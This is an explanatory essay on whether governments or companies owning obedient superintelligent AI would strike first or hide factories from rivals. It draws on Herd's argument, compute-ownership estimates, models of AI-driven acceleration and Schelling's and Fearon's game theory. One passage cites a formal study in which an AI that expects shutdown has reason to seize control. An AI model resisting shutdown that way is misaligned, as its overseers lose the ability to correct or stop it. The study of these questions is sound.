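# Preemptive strikes and concealment in a world of superintelligent AI

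## What is the scenario, and what does it assume?

The scenario assumes that a handful of governments or companies each control an AI system far better than the best human experts at research, engineering and strategy. Each system obeys its owner, and each owner has enough computing power to run a vast number of copies, so a technology that would take human scientists decades might take months. No owner is far ahead of the others. Some writers on AI safety think that peace between such owners would be unstable. Any of them might soon find a way to disable all the others, and they would all know this, so waiting would mean trusting everyone else to wait too. The owners would then have a reason to strike early, and people who could not strike would have a reason to hide.

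Nobody has built a superintelligent AI. The scenario is a chain of reasoning about the future, supported only by game theory, the history of nuclear weapons and estimates of how much AI could speed up technology. It assumes that the AI obeys people and that the danger comes from the orders they give it, unlike the better-known worry that AI systems will escape human control and pursue their own goals.

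### The terms

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, engineering and strategy. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on who might hold power after rapid AI progress, quotes an early version of the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. His reasoning doesn't establish how fast this would happen, and much of the scenario depends on that.

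Compute is the computing power, measured in chips and operations, available to train and run AI systems. It matters here because AI systems, unlike human experts, can be copied easily, so an owner with twice the chips can run roughly twice as many copies of its best system.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, even if they combine against it. Strong countries today mostly trade with weaker ones rather than conquer them. *Paths to singleton* attributes this to the resources conquest consumes and to the destruction of much of what the conqueror wanted, since the most valuable resource is often the other people and their skills. Advanced AI could weaken both reasons. A much stronger attacker might win using few resources, and it could load copies of its own system onto captured chips, losing little of their value.

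Military writers distinguish two kinds of first attack. A preemptive strike is meant to counter an attack that the striker believes is imminent. Israel's government gave this justification for its June 1967 strike, which destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, when no attack is imminent, as when Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. Sabotaging a rival's data center would be preventive if the rival's AI system were two years from completion, and preemptive if the rival had just ordered its finished system to attack. The distinction is less clear when a new weapon takes only weeks to develop.

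### Herd's argument

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) briefly sets out the scenario. It considers what happens if researchers solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend them to have. Herd mostly writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area, and he expects AGI to improve itself into superintelligence fairly soon afterwards.

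He first argues that the earliest such systems will follow orders. The people who run AI projects like power, in his view, and naturally prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. He also thinks a system that follows instructions is easier to build than one that reliably does what is good for humanity, partly because its owner can notice and correct mistakes. Even if that claim is weak, he expects project leaders to use it as an excuse for building systems that obey them.

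The scenario next assumes that nobody stops the spread. The first owner could in principle perform a "pivotal act", a single action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system. Herd argues that if progress is fairly gradual, the first system will be nowhere near able to release tiny machines that melt the world's AI chips. It would have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their projects and then monitor everyone to stop new ones. Such an attempt could fail or set off a nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try. He thinks governments are more likely to try, and more likely to start a war by trying.

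So the number of owners grows, and each has a system that can improve itself. Herd asks how long it will be until one owner tells their system to hide, improve itself and take over. The hidden system would set up factories in which robots build more robots and more factories, and use the output to run more and better AI. It would keep developing weapons until it had one that worked and whose downsides its owner would accept. If rivals could find the factories, it would build underground, and if they could search underground, it would build away from Earth. This growth compounds, so the first to start probably wins.

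Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played once. In the standard two-player version, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who betrays now can expect punishment later. A war that leaves one side in permanent control removes that deterrent, because the loser never gets a chance to retaliate.

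The risk of an attack grows with the number of owners. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each owner independently has a 2 percent chance of attacking in any given year. With five owners, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 10 percent. With fifty, it is about 64 percent, which five owners would reach in ten years. This is close to Herd's conclusion after two days of discussion that a handful of governments with superintelligent systems could probably survive one another for a while, but not indefinitely, unless the systems found ways of cooperating that nobody has yet thought of.

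*Paths to singleton* describes a similar dilemma, which arises because moving resources from production to fighting takes time and money. A group of AI systems might all do best by trading and never arming, but the first to retool for conflict would gain a large advantage. A weaker system that specialized in fighting could seize the resources of a stronger one that had neglected defense. The essay adds that the attacker's plan could fail, since a coalition could punish anyone who took resources by force, and potential victims could rig their hardware to become useless if captured.

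"Prisoner's dilemma" describes the scenario only loosely, though, because every player in a prisoner's dilemma prefers betrayal. Herd expects most owners to prefer peace, and he fears the one who doesn't.

Herd lists some possible methods of attack in rising order of effect: drones or missiles aimed at rival owners and their data centers, faked messages that trick nuclear states into firing at each other, objects dropped from orbit, and making the sun explode. The first requires little that armies don't already have, but nobody knows of any mechanism for the last. The argument doesn't depend on the exotic methods. It holds only if at least one method, whether on the list or not yet thought of, would work against opponents who also have superintelligent help.

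In May 2026 Herd responded to an argument that several powers could maintain a stable balance by catching and punishing attackers. He granted that this might hold while AI stays near the human level. But he thought superintelligence would break the argument's assumptions that victims survive an attack, that someone can punish the attacker, and that the contest takes place in a finite area everyone can watch. If he controlled such a system, he might first place some assets outside that area, underground or in space, where rivals could not monitor them. He would then build more as fast as possible. A sufficiently ruthless owner might attack as soon as it had a new weapon, and would care little about retaliation that could not destroy the owner or its backups.

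### If an attack could win, why would nobody have made it earlier?

Herd claims that a pivotal act would be too hard for the first owner, but that whoever attacks first later on would probably win. One reader of the original post thought these claims conflict, because a winning attack is a pivotal act. If the attack lets the winner stop new rivals from arising, the reader argued, then a pivotal act was feasible after all. Otherwise the winner gains very little, because somebody else will build another system and displace the attacker.

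Herd conceded that the same capabilities serve both purposes. But he argued that an act can be feasible and still be difficult and bloody, so decent people will put it off, possibly until it has become even bloodier. The person who finally acts may also be the worst of the owners, because someone with more selfish plans would find it easier than a good person would to order a machine to hide and raise a robot army.

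The objection seriously weakens the scenario's timetable. If winning is possible at all, it may well be possible early, when there are only one or two owners. Herd came to a similar view. In an edit two days after posting, he wrote that the danger now seemed so obvious that the first group or groups in control would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at some risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide halt to further development, enforce it with as little force as they could, and share the benefits widely enough to bring other governments along. His edit changes the scenario from a late fight among many owners to an early preventive strike to stop others from developing the technology.

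His reply about the worst actor also makes the claim depend on who is willing to attack, which is a matter of psychology and politics, and on how many owners there are. There may be nobody among three owners who would kill millions for control of the future, but there almost certainly is somebody among three hundred. Even a decent owner has a respectable motive for striking first if they believe that a crueler rival will eventually strike.

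### Five premises

The argument comes down to five claims.

1. The lead is large. One owner can get so far ahead, in the open or in secret, that the others cannot catch up in time to matter.
2. Attack beats defense. Something among the new weapons works even against defenders who have superintelligent systems too.
3. Retaliation fails. The attacker destroys its rivals' means of hitting back, or survives the blow, or doesn't care about it.
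4. Hiding works. An owner can build factories, computers and weapons on a large scale without its rivals finding them.
5. Agreements fail. The owners cannot make, check and enforce a bargain that each of them prefers to attacking.

Herd's commenters challenged the second assumption most strongly. One argued that defenders can grow exponentially too, so the balance between attack and defense could stay the same even if everything else changed. Herd replied that more scrupulous people would hesitate to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, over to military industry, so the ruthless would start growing first. Physics also seems to him to favor the attacker, since releasing a great deal of energy is much easier than building something that can withstand it, though he acknowledged that "the reality is unknown."

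Another commenter observed that every owner of a superintelligent AI would have superhuman advice. If fighting would probably end in disaster and a better cooperative arrangement existed, each AI would presumably tell its owner so. Herd hoped such an arrangement existed but was unsure. He was more favorable to a proposal to share the gains from AI so generously that nobody would have much reason to fight over them. He thought this could stabilize relations among a few owners and let them act together to keep the technology from spreading further.

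The premises depend on one another. Hiding helps an attacker gain a lead, protects it from retaliation, and undermines agreements, because nobody can verify a promise about factories they can't find. A large enough lead might also make up for weapons that favor defense in an even contest. Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd cites, allows for this when he says that the case for an early pivotal act requires a kind of warfare in which either the attacker or the more intelligent side wins, and which somebody can prepare cheaply or quietly. These connections make the odds hard to estimate. Five independent claims at even odds would all be true about 3 percent of the time, but these claims are far from independent, and evidence that hiding is impossible would count against several of them at once.

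### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

No current AI system is superintelligent in this sense. A superintelligent system would have to outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including running a research program from choosing the question to finishing the technology. The strongest models beat specialists at many well-specified tasks, but people still decide what research the leading AI companies pursue. There are also no factories that can copy themselves without human workers.

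The real companies that most closely resemble the owners in the scenario are American. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, gives estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and records where the chips come from in *AI Chip Owners*. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, converting other chips into Nvidia H100s by their peak rate of calculation.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
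|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly rented, from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Presumably mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly rented, from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Presumably mostly Meta's, with some rented |
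| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

These are large numbers, but they are far from unlimited compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and all five developers together probably used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated than use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, with Google owning the most. Some of the rivals also rent compute from each other. Anthropic rents from Google, and SpaceX now leases capacity to both.

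Governments also have some control over the supply of AI compute. Since 2022 about 72 percent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That ratio is roughly seven to one, but 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at sixteen to one, so the United States is clearly ahead by an uncertain margin. China's best models nonetheless score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Rivals are therefore close behind in what their systems can do, but they could run far fewer copies.

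Part of China's supply of computing power also depends on American permission. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of that supply comes from data centers abroad. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule.

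## How far ahead could a leader get, and how fast?

American AI developers are roughly six and a half months ahead of Chinese ones, which at present isn't enough for either side to dominate the other. The same lead could matter far more if AI were improving faster. If two rivals follow the same path but one started earlier, the ratio of their capabilities is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

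| Capability doubles every | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times | 17 million times |

These ratios are hard to interpret without a unit of capability. Researchers often use effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation, effective compute has tripled. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced an improvement about as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models. On that scale, a fourfold lead is about a fifth of a step, and a 64-fold lead is only about three-fifths.

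Today's pace is close to the middle row of the table. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Combined, these give growth of 12 to 15 times a year, or a doubling about every three months. At that rate, six and a half months corresponds to a factor of about four. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag by about three months on average, or a factor of about two. These conversions are rough because good data on training runs mostly stop in 2024.

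The simple model also assumes that the lag stays fixed, but a follower can shorten it by copying or stealing, and a leader with more chips may lengthen it. Even if the lag stays fixed, diminishing returns can shrink the lead. If the leader's growth slows from monthly doublings to yearly ones, its 64-fold lead falls to about 1.4-fold once the follower has gone through the same fast period. A lead that large might therefore last only about six months unless the leader uses it.

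### AI that improves AI

Growth could speed up because AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of very capable AI, divide this process into three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, with robots, build more chip factories. They expect companies to automate the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies already own the data about how their staff do it. Chip design depends on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice, and making the chips requires advanced robotics.

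Training a new leading model takes about three months, and adjusting an existing one takes much less. Introducing a new chip technology in factories and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. So during a sudden intelligence explosion driven by software, the leader would have roughly the chips it started with.

Whether the software loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software quality also doubles research effort. If each doubling of the total effort spent so far yields *r* doublings of software quality, then each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. The doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

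Davidson and colleagues cite a study with a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last. If the first took three months, growth in the model would become infinite in a little over two years, so something the model leaves out would have to stop it sooner. At 0.4, which is also within the study's range, the first three doublings would take 3, 8 and 24 months, and progress would keep slowing.

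They put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. Adding automated chip design raises it to about 75 percent, and adding automated chip production raises it to about 90 percent. These odds assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that regulation, war and other human obstacles don't intervene. The later loops seem more reliable because robots that can build everything they need, including more robots, can double their output by doubling their numbers, even without new ideas.

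Physical limits would eventually end the gains from better software, better chips and more chips. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could multiply effective compute by 10 trillion before progress ran out, or about four steps the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips might add two steps, and more chips another two, or up to five if people captured all the Sun's energy. If these guesses are anywhere near right, a leader could advance a long way before reaching physical limits, but most of the gains from hardware would come late.

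### Is the loop already running?

Companies already use AI heavily to build AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Lead" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were running at any moment on the company's busiest internal platform. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, which would require the AI to find the problem, work out a solution, and test and deploy it without a person.

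The rise from February to August is striking, but Anthropic designed the index, used it to measure its own work and published the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The index also measures who does the work rather than how much faster the work goes.

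Other evidence points in the same direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems scored about 20 percent in 2024 and nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. Estimates of how much of Anthropic's code its models now write range from 80 percent (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) to more than 90 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). However, reproducing a paper's results is easier than doing valuable new research, and a company can merge a lot of code without learning much.

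The size of a lead depends most on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next one even faster. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better algorithms make better AI, which adds to research effort, which makes better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a one percent change in another. If the product is above 1, the loop keeps accelerating on its own.

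They take the first elasticity, the return on research effort, to be about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many AI tests. When effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, the score rises by about 6.5 points. So the loop needs each extra point to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

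The best available estimate is about 9 percent a point, rather than 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Over the same period, AI assistance went from no clear benefit for engineers to a fourfold speed-up, if Anthropic's staff judged it correctly in a survey. At 15 percent a point, the speed-up would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, and they think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

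That evidence is decent for the recent past but weak for the next two years. The authors have almost no direct measurements of the most important number, which they think is rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The authors' result also doesn't contradict Davidson's even odds, because his estimate is for research that AI has fully automated, which nobody has achieved yet.

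An acceleration could also be brief or lopsided. If training a model has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, making that part infinitely efficient would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting bursts of progress "growth spurts." They also expect the fastest progress in tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and software. A company might become far better at making AI models that score well on tests but only slightly better at making a reliable missile.

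Even a large acceleration would take some time to turn today's gap into a huge one. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as they do now and the number of chips stayed the same, a rival six and a half months behind on the same path would be about 400 times behind, which is nearly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That might make one side's engineers clearly better than the other's, but whether it would be enough to win a war is unknown.

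### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. It would matter for war because an army needs thousands of finished interceptors, not just designs, to shoot down missiles. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly this could happen. It assumes AI that can do human cognitive work but isn't superintelligent, and no new technology beyond the robots.

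Building twice as many factories today would be pointless, because nobody could staff them. Rich economies therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace things that wear out. If factories could build robots to do the work, owners could put nearly all the output into building more factories. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor paid at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

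Binder uses US government tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself without human workers. He finds that the system could double about once a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. If owners reinvested only half the output, it would double every 20 months. He thinks these figures are probably conservative, since the tables describe factories designed for people.

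Growth would be much slower at first, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. If two rivals started at the same size, the one that began six months later would have only about 8 percent less generating capacity during that first doubling. Once the economy is doubling yearly, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production.

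A slower loop gives followers more time to respond, and a follower may be better at running that loop. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to favor the owners of chips and algorithms, probably in the United States. An explosion that also depends on chip design would give some power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have much of the chip industry. If progress depends mainly on factories, China and the Gulf states may do well, because they have a strong industrial base and looser regulation. So the country that leads in software might lose its advantage when the contest moves to production.

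Binder's estimate shows that a fully automated economy could grow this fast with known methods. No such economy exists, and the estimate doesn't cover when construction or mining will be automated. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. Binder replies that they usually assume AI will never be able to do most human work. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish that AI will be able to do that work.

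### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a lead that keeps widening without any attack. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. The essay instead assumes that growth speeds up as output rises, because more output buys more AI and robot labor, which produces more output. It uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant, so each country's growth rate is proportional to its output.

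Under this equation, a country that starts out twice as large as its rival is 11 times as large as the rival by the time it has grown tenfold, because the rival has not yet doubled. If the process continued, the leader would eventually produce almost everything in the world.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if other countries traded with one another, they would grow faster than the United States. To outgrow the rest, a country or trading bloc would have to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks one country could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off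 trade would be expensive at first, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.

Copying is a bigger problem for the leader. Discovering a technology is harder than imitating it, which is one reason Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model was enough on its own to help others reproduce it. It included a graph of how performance improved as the model spent more computation on an answer. A company that sells access to its AI lets competitors train their own systems on its answers. Robots and chips are hard to keep secret from anyone who can buy one and take it apart.

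Forethought also points out that most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would make the most money by selling AI advice to, say, German factories, and the new robots would be in Germany. The government could forbid this, but doing so would sacrifice a lot of revenue and might send customers to Chinese competitors. Forethought concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states might make that effort, as might a small group that had seized power in the leading country.

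However, secrets may become easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that human spies and careless employees would stop mattering once AI did all the sensitive research, because no humans would know the secrets. A more advanced AI would also be better at keeping hackers out. The commenter thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

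That argument applies to the period after the takeoff begins. Before then, people still work with the systems, and the leader's most valuable possession is a file that someone could steal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China could easily infiltrate American AI companies. Stealing the algorithms could shorten the lag, while a thief with the finished model could start an intelligence explosion immediately and might move faster than the victim by taking less care. To keep a six-month lead, the leader therefore has to secure its systems before they are good enough to help much with security.

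### What computing power cannot buy

Some discussions of this scenario assume that each owner has nearly unlimited compute. This limiting case is useful because it shows what would still constrain them. An owner would still have to wait for things to happen in the physical world. In an example that The Next Web takes from Anthropic, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use until people have used it for decades.

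Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, is that speeding up part of a job can't make the whole job shorter than the part left over. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, and one of those years goes to physical tests. Even with infinitely fast thinking, it would still take a year. If testing and construction took five of the ten years, infinitely fast thinking would only halve the time. Anthropic has already met a mild version of this problem. Its AI writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

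A clever enough system could also reduce the remaining part by planning fewer and better experiments, running many of them at once, and replacing some with simulations. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive tests since 1992, partly by simulating them on supercomputers. But those simulations rely on data from more than a thousand real explosions, which the designer of an entirely new weapon wouldn't have.

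AI research depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training of its products. If AI researchers multiply but the chips for their experiments don't, many of them will have to wait for chips. Economists' attempts to measure how far clever thinking can replace these experiments have so far been inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements also seem to help only in very large training runs, so a good idea might be useless until someone builds a data center large enough to use it.

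Data centers need electricity and local approval. *Situational Awareness* predicts that electricity and industrial mobilization, rather than chips, will limit the largest ones, and that a trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts. China has an advantage in electricity because it added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects. Materials are less of an obstacle. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's automated economy, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time to about two years.

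Some problems stay out of reach however many chips someone has. Guessing a secret encryption key gets twice as hard with each added binary digit, or bit. Davidson and colleagues allow for about 100 billion billion times as much computing power from better chips, more factories and all the Sun's energy combined. That increase would let an attacker search keys only 66 bits longer than before. Modern keys are often 256 bits long, and lengthening them takes little extra computing. Weather forecasting has a similar limit, because small errors grow exponentially and a much better computer extends the forecast by only a few days. A superintelligent attacker would probably look for a way around such problems, for instance by stealing the key, but it couldn't count on finding one.

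### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and months to dig in. The coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. *Situational Awareness* puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, especially guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and sensors that worked at night and in dust.

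He then argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. This assumes that AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that each year of lead equals ten or more years of technology. At ten years per year, a six-month lead would amount to about five years, well short of the technology gap in the Gulf War. For six months to equal 25 years, military technology would have to advance 50 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century.

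This would have to include manufacturing. The American army ordered prototypes of its M1 Abrams tank in 1973, received the first production models in 1980, and fought Iraq with them in 1991. Lockheed won the contract for a stealth demonstrator in 1976, and the F-117 stealth bomber entered service in 1983. American aircraft had been dropping laser-guided bombs since the Vietnam War. The coalition's advantage came from weapons that had taken about seven years to develop, years of factory production after that, and crews who had trained on them. A superintelligent designer could greatly shorten development, but production depends on the slower industrial loop.

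Technology was only part of the reason for the victory. The coalition had five months to assemble its forces without interference, and it bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the ground war started. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the result came from advanced weapons meeting badly prepared defenders. Iraqi crews piled loose sand around their tanks, which revealed the tanks' positions and didn't stop American shells. US Marines with much older tanks also suffered few losses. In simulations of one major tank battle that Biddle examined, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis had prepared their positions properly or the Americans had no thermal sights.

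If Biddle is right, the analogy fits a superintelligent power attacking an army with no comparable help. It fits two superintelligent powers six months apart much less well, because the weaker one could use its own AI to catch mistakes such as hiding tanks behind loose sand. The coalition also sought only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and it left Saddam Hussein's government in power. A decisive strategic advantage would require much more, including protection against nuclear retaliation, which Iraq could not threaten.

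Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. His examples include superhuman hacking that shuts down an opponent's military, and small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders. A leader in a hurry would probably have to rely on weapons like these rather than a new tank fleet, because software needs no factory and a few thousand drones need only a small one.

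## When does striking first pay?

A leader who could win with software and a few thousand drones would still need a reason to attack. Some owners might want to rule, but most owners in Herd's scenario would rather have peace. Theorists of war have long tried to explain how two sides that both prefer peace can end up fighting.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether mutual fear alone could push two rational players into war. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, and the homeowner may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Each then has a reason to fire first in self-defense,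 which gives the other a stronger reason to do the same.

It is natural to suppose that a small initial risk would grow with each round of "he thinks that I think." Schelling tried to show this mathematically and couldn't. He first gave each layer of suspicion its own probability, but nothing in the situation determined the values for the deeper layers. So he built a simpler game with these payoffs for each player:

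| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 1 | −0.5 |
| You attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both players, so they would hold back if each were sure the other would. Schelling then added a chance, known to both, that a player who has decided to hold back will attack anyway, because of a mistake, irrationality or a secret preference for war. If that chance is 20 percent for each player, mutual restraint is worth 0.64 to each and attacking a rival who means to hold back is worth 0.4, so both still hold back. At 80 percent, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack.

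Fear therefore has no effect on the players' choices in this game up to a threshold, and beyond it makes war certain. The risk doesn't grow gradually. If peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, both players hold back only while each one's chance of attacking by mistake is below 1 − *h*. This threshold is 50 percent in Schelling's example, but it would be only 10 percent if a successful surprise attack were worth 0.9. One unreliable player is enough to cause a war. If one player has an 80 percent chance of attacking by mistake and the other has a 20 percent chance, the steadier player attacks in order to be first, and the unreliable one, expecting this, attacks deliberately.

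Superintelligence could lower the threshold much further, because the loser might never recover. If being surprised means a loss of 10 instead of 0.5 and everything else in the game stays the same, a 5 percent chance of attack is enough to make both sides strike. If the loss is 100, half a percent is enough. This calculation keeps Schelling's assumption that a player who attacks at the same time as its rival avoids the worst outcome. The assumption would be false if both sides' attacks did their full damage, as they might in a nuclear war.

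Schelling also found that a player can gain by losing the ability to surprise. Suppose one player has a 60 percent chance of attacking by mistake and the other a 20 percent chance. The steadier player does best by striking first, so both fight. If the steadier player can't achieve surprise, striking first gains it nothing, so it holds back. Because its rival knows this, both avoid war. This is one reason nuclear strategists came to favor missiles in silos and submarines, which a surprise attack can't easily destroy. An AI owner might similarly be safer if rivals could watch its factories.

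*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies a similar game to people and an AI system that might disobey them. The people either trust the system or shut it down, and the system either stays peaceful or seizes control. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, so a system that expects a shutdown has more reason to rebel. Obedient systems would remove that conflict, but their owners would still play the same game with each other.

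### Why a rising power's promises fail

Unlike Schelling's players, real governments can talk to each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they don't negotiate the result that a war would produce and avoid the losses from fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates the puzzle with two countries called Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of winning, both should prefer dividing the disputed prize roughly 80 to 20 over going to war. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would do 10 worth of damage to each country. Fighting would then leave Strongland with 70 on average and Weakville with 10, so both would do better with any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90.

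Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might fight. First, they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. An AI company that has made a breakthrough might conceal it to avoid provoking an attack, while one that has fallen behind might bluff. Second, two states may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer to war.

The commitment problem matters most when power is about to shift. Suppose Weakville will finish a superior AI system next year and will then have an 80 percent chance of winning. The prize is worth 100, but only 10 of that arrives this year. Strongland can still expect 70 from fighting now. Both countries would do better under a deal that gave Strongland 75 in total and Weakville 25. But next year Weakville could expect 62 from fighting over the remaining 90, so it would have no reason to accept 25. It would willingly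 leave Strongland at most 28. Even if Strongland takes all of this year's 10, peace gives it at most 38, so it attacks.

Weakville could promise never to use its new strength, and its present leaders could mean it, but Strongland has no way to hold them to the promise once the balance has changed. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, preemptive attacks when moving first gives an advantage, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. His example of a concession that changes future power is the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Germany Czechoslovakia's border defenses along with land and left the country much easier to conquer the following March. Similarly, an owner of AI chips that hands over a fifth of them in exchange for peace will be in a weaker position when its rival next asks for something.

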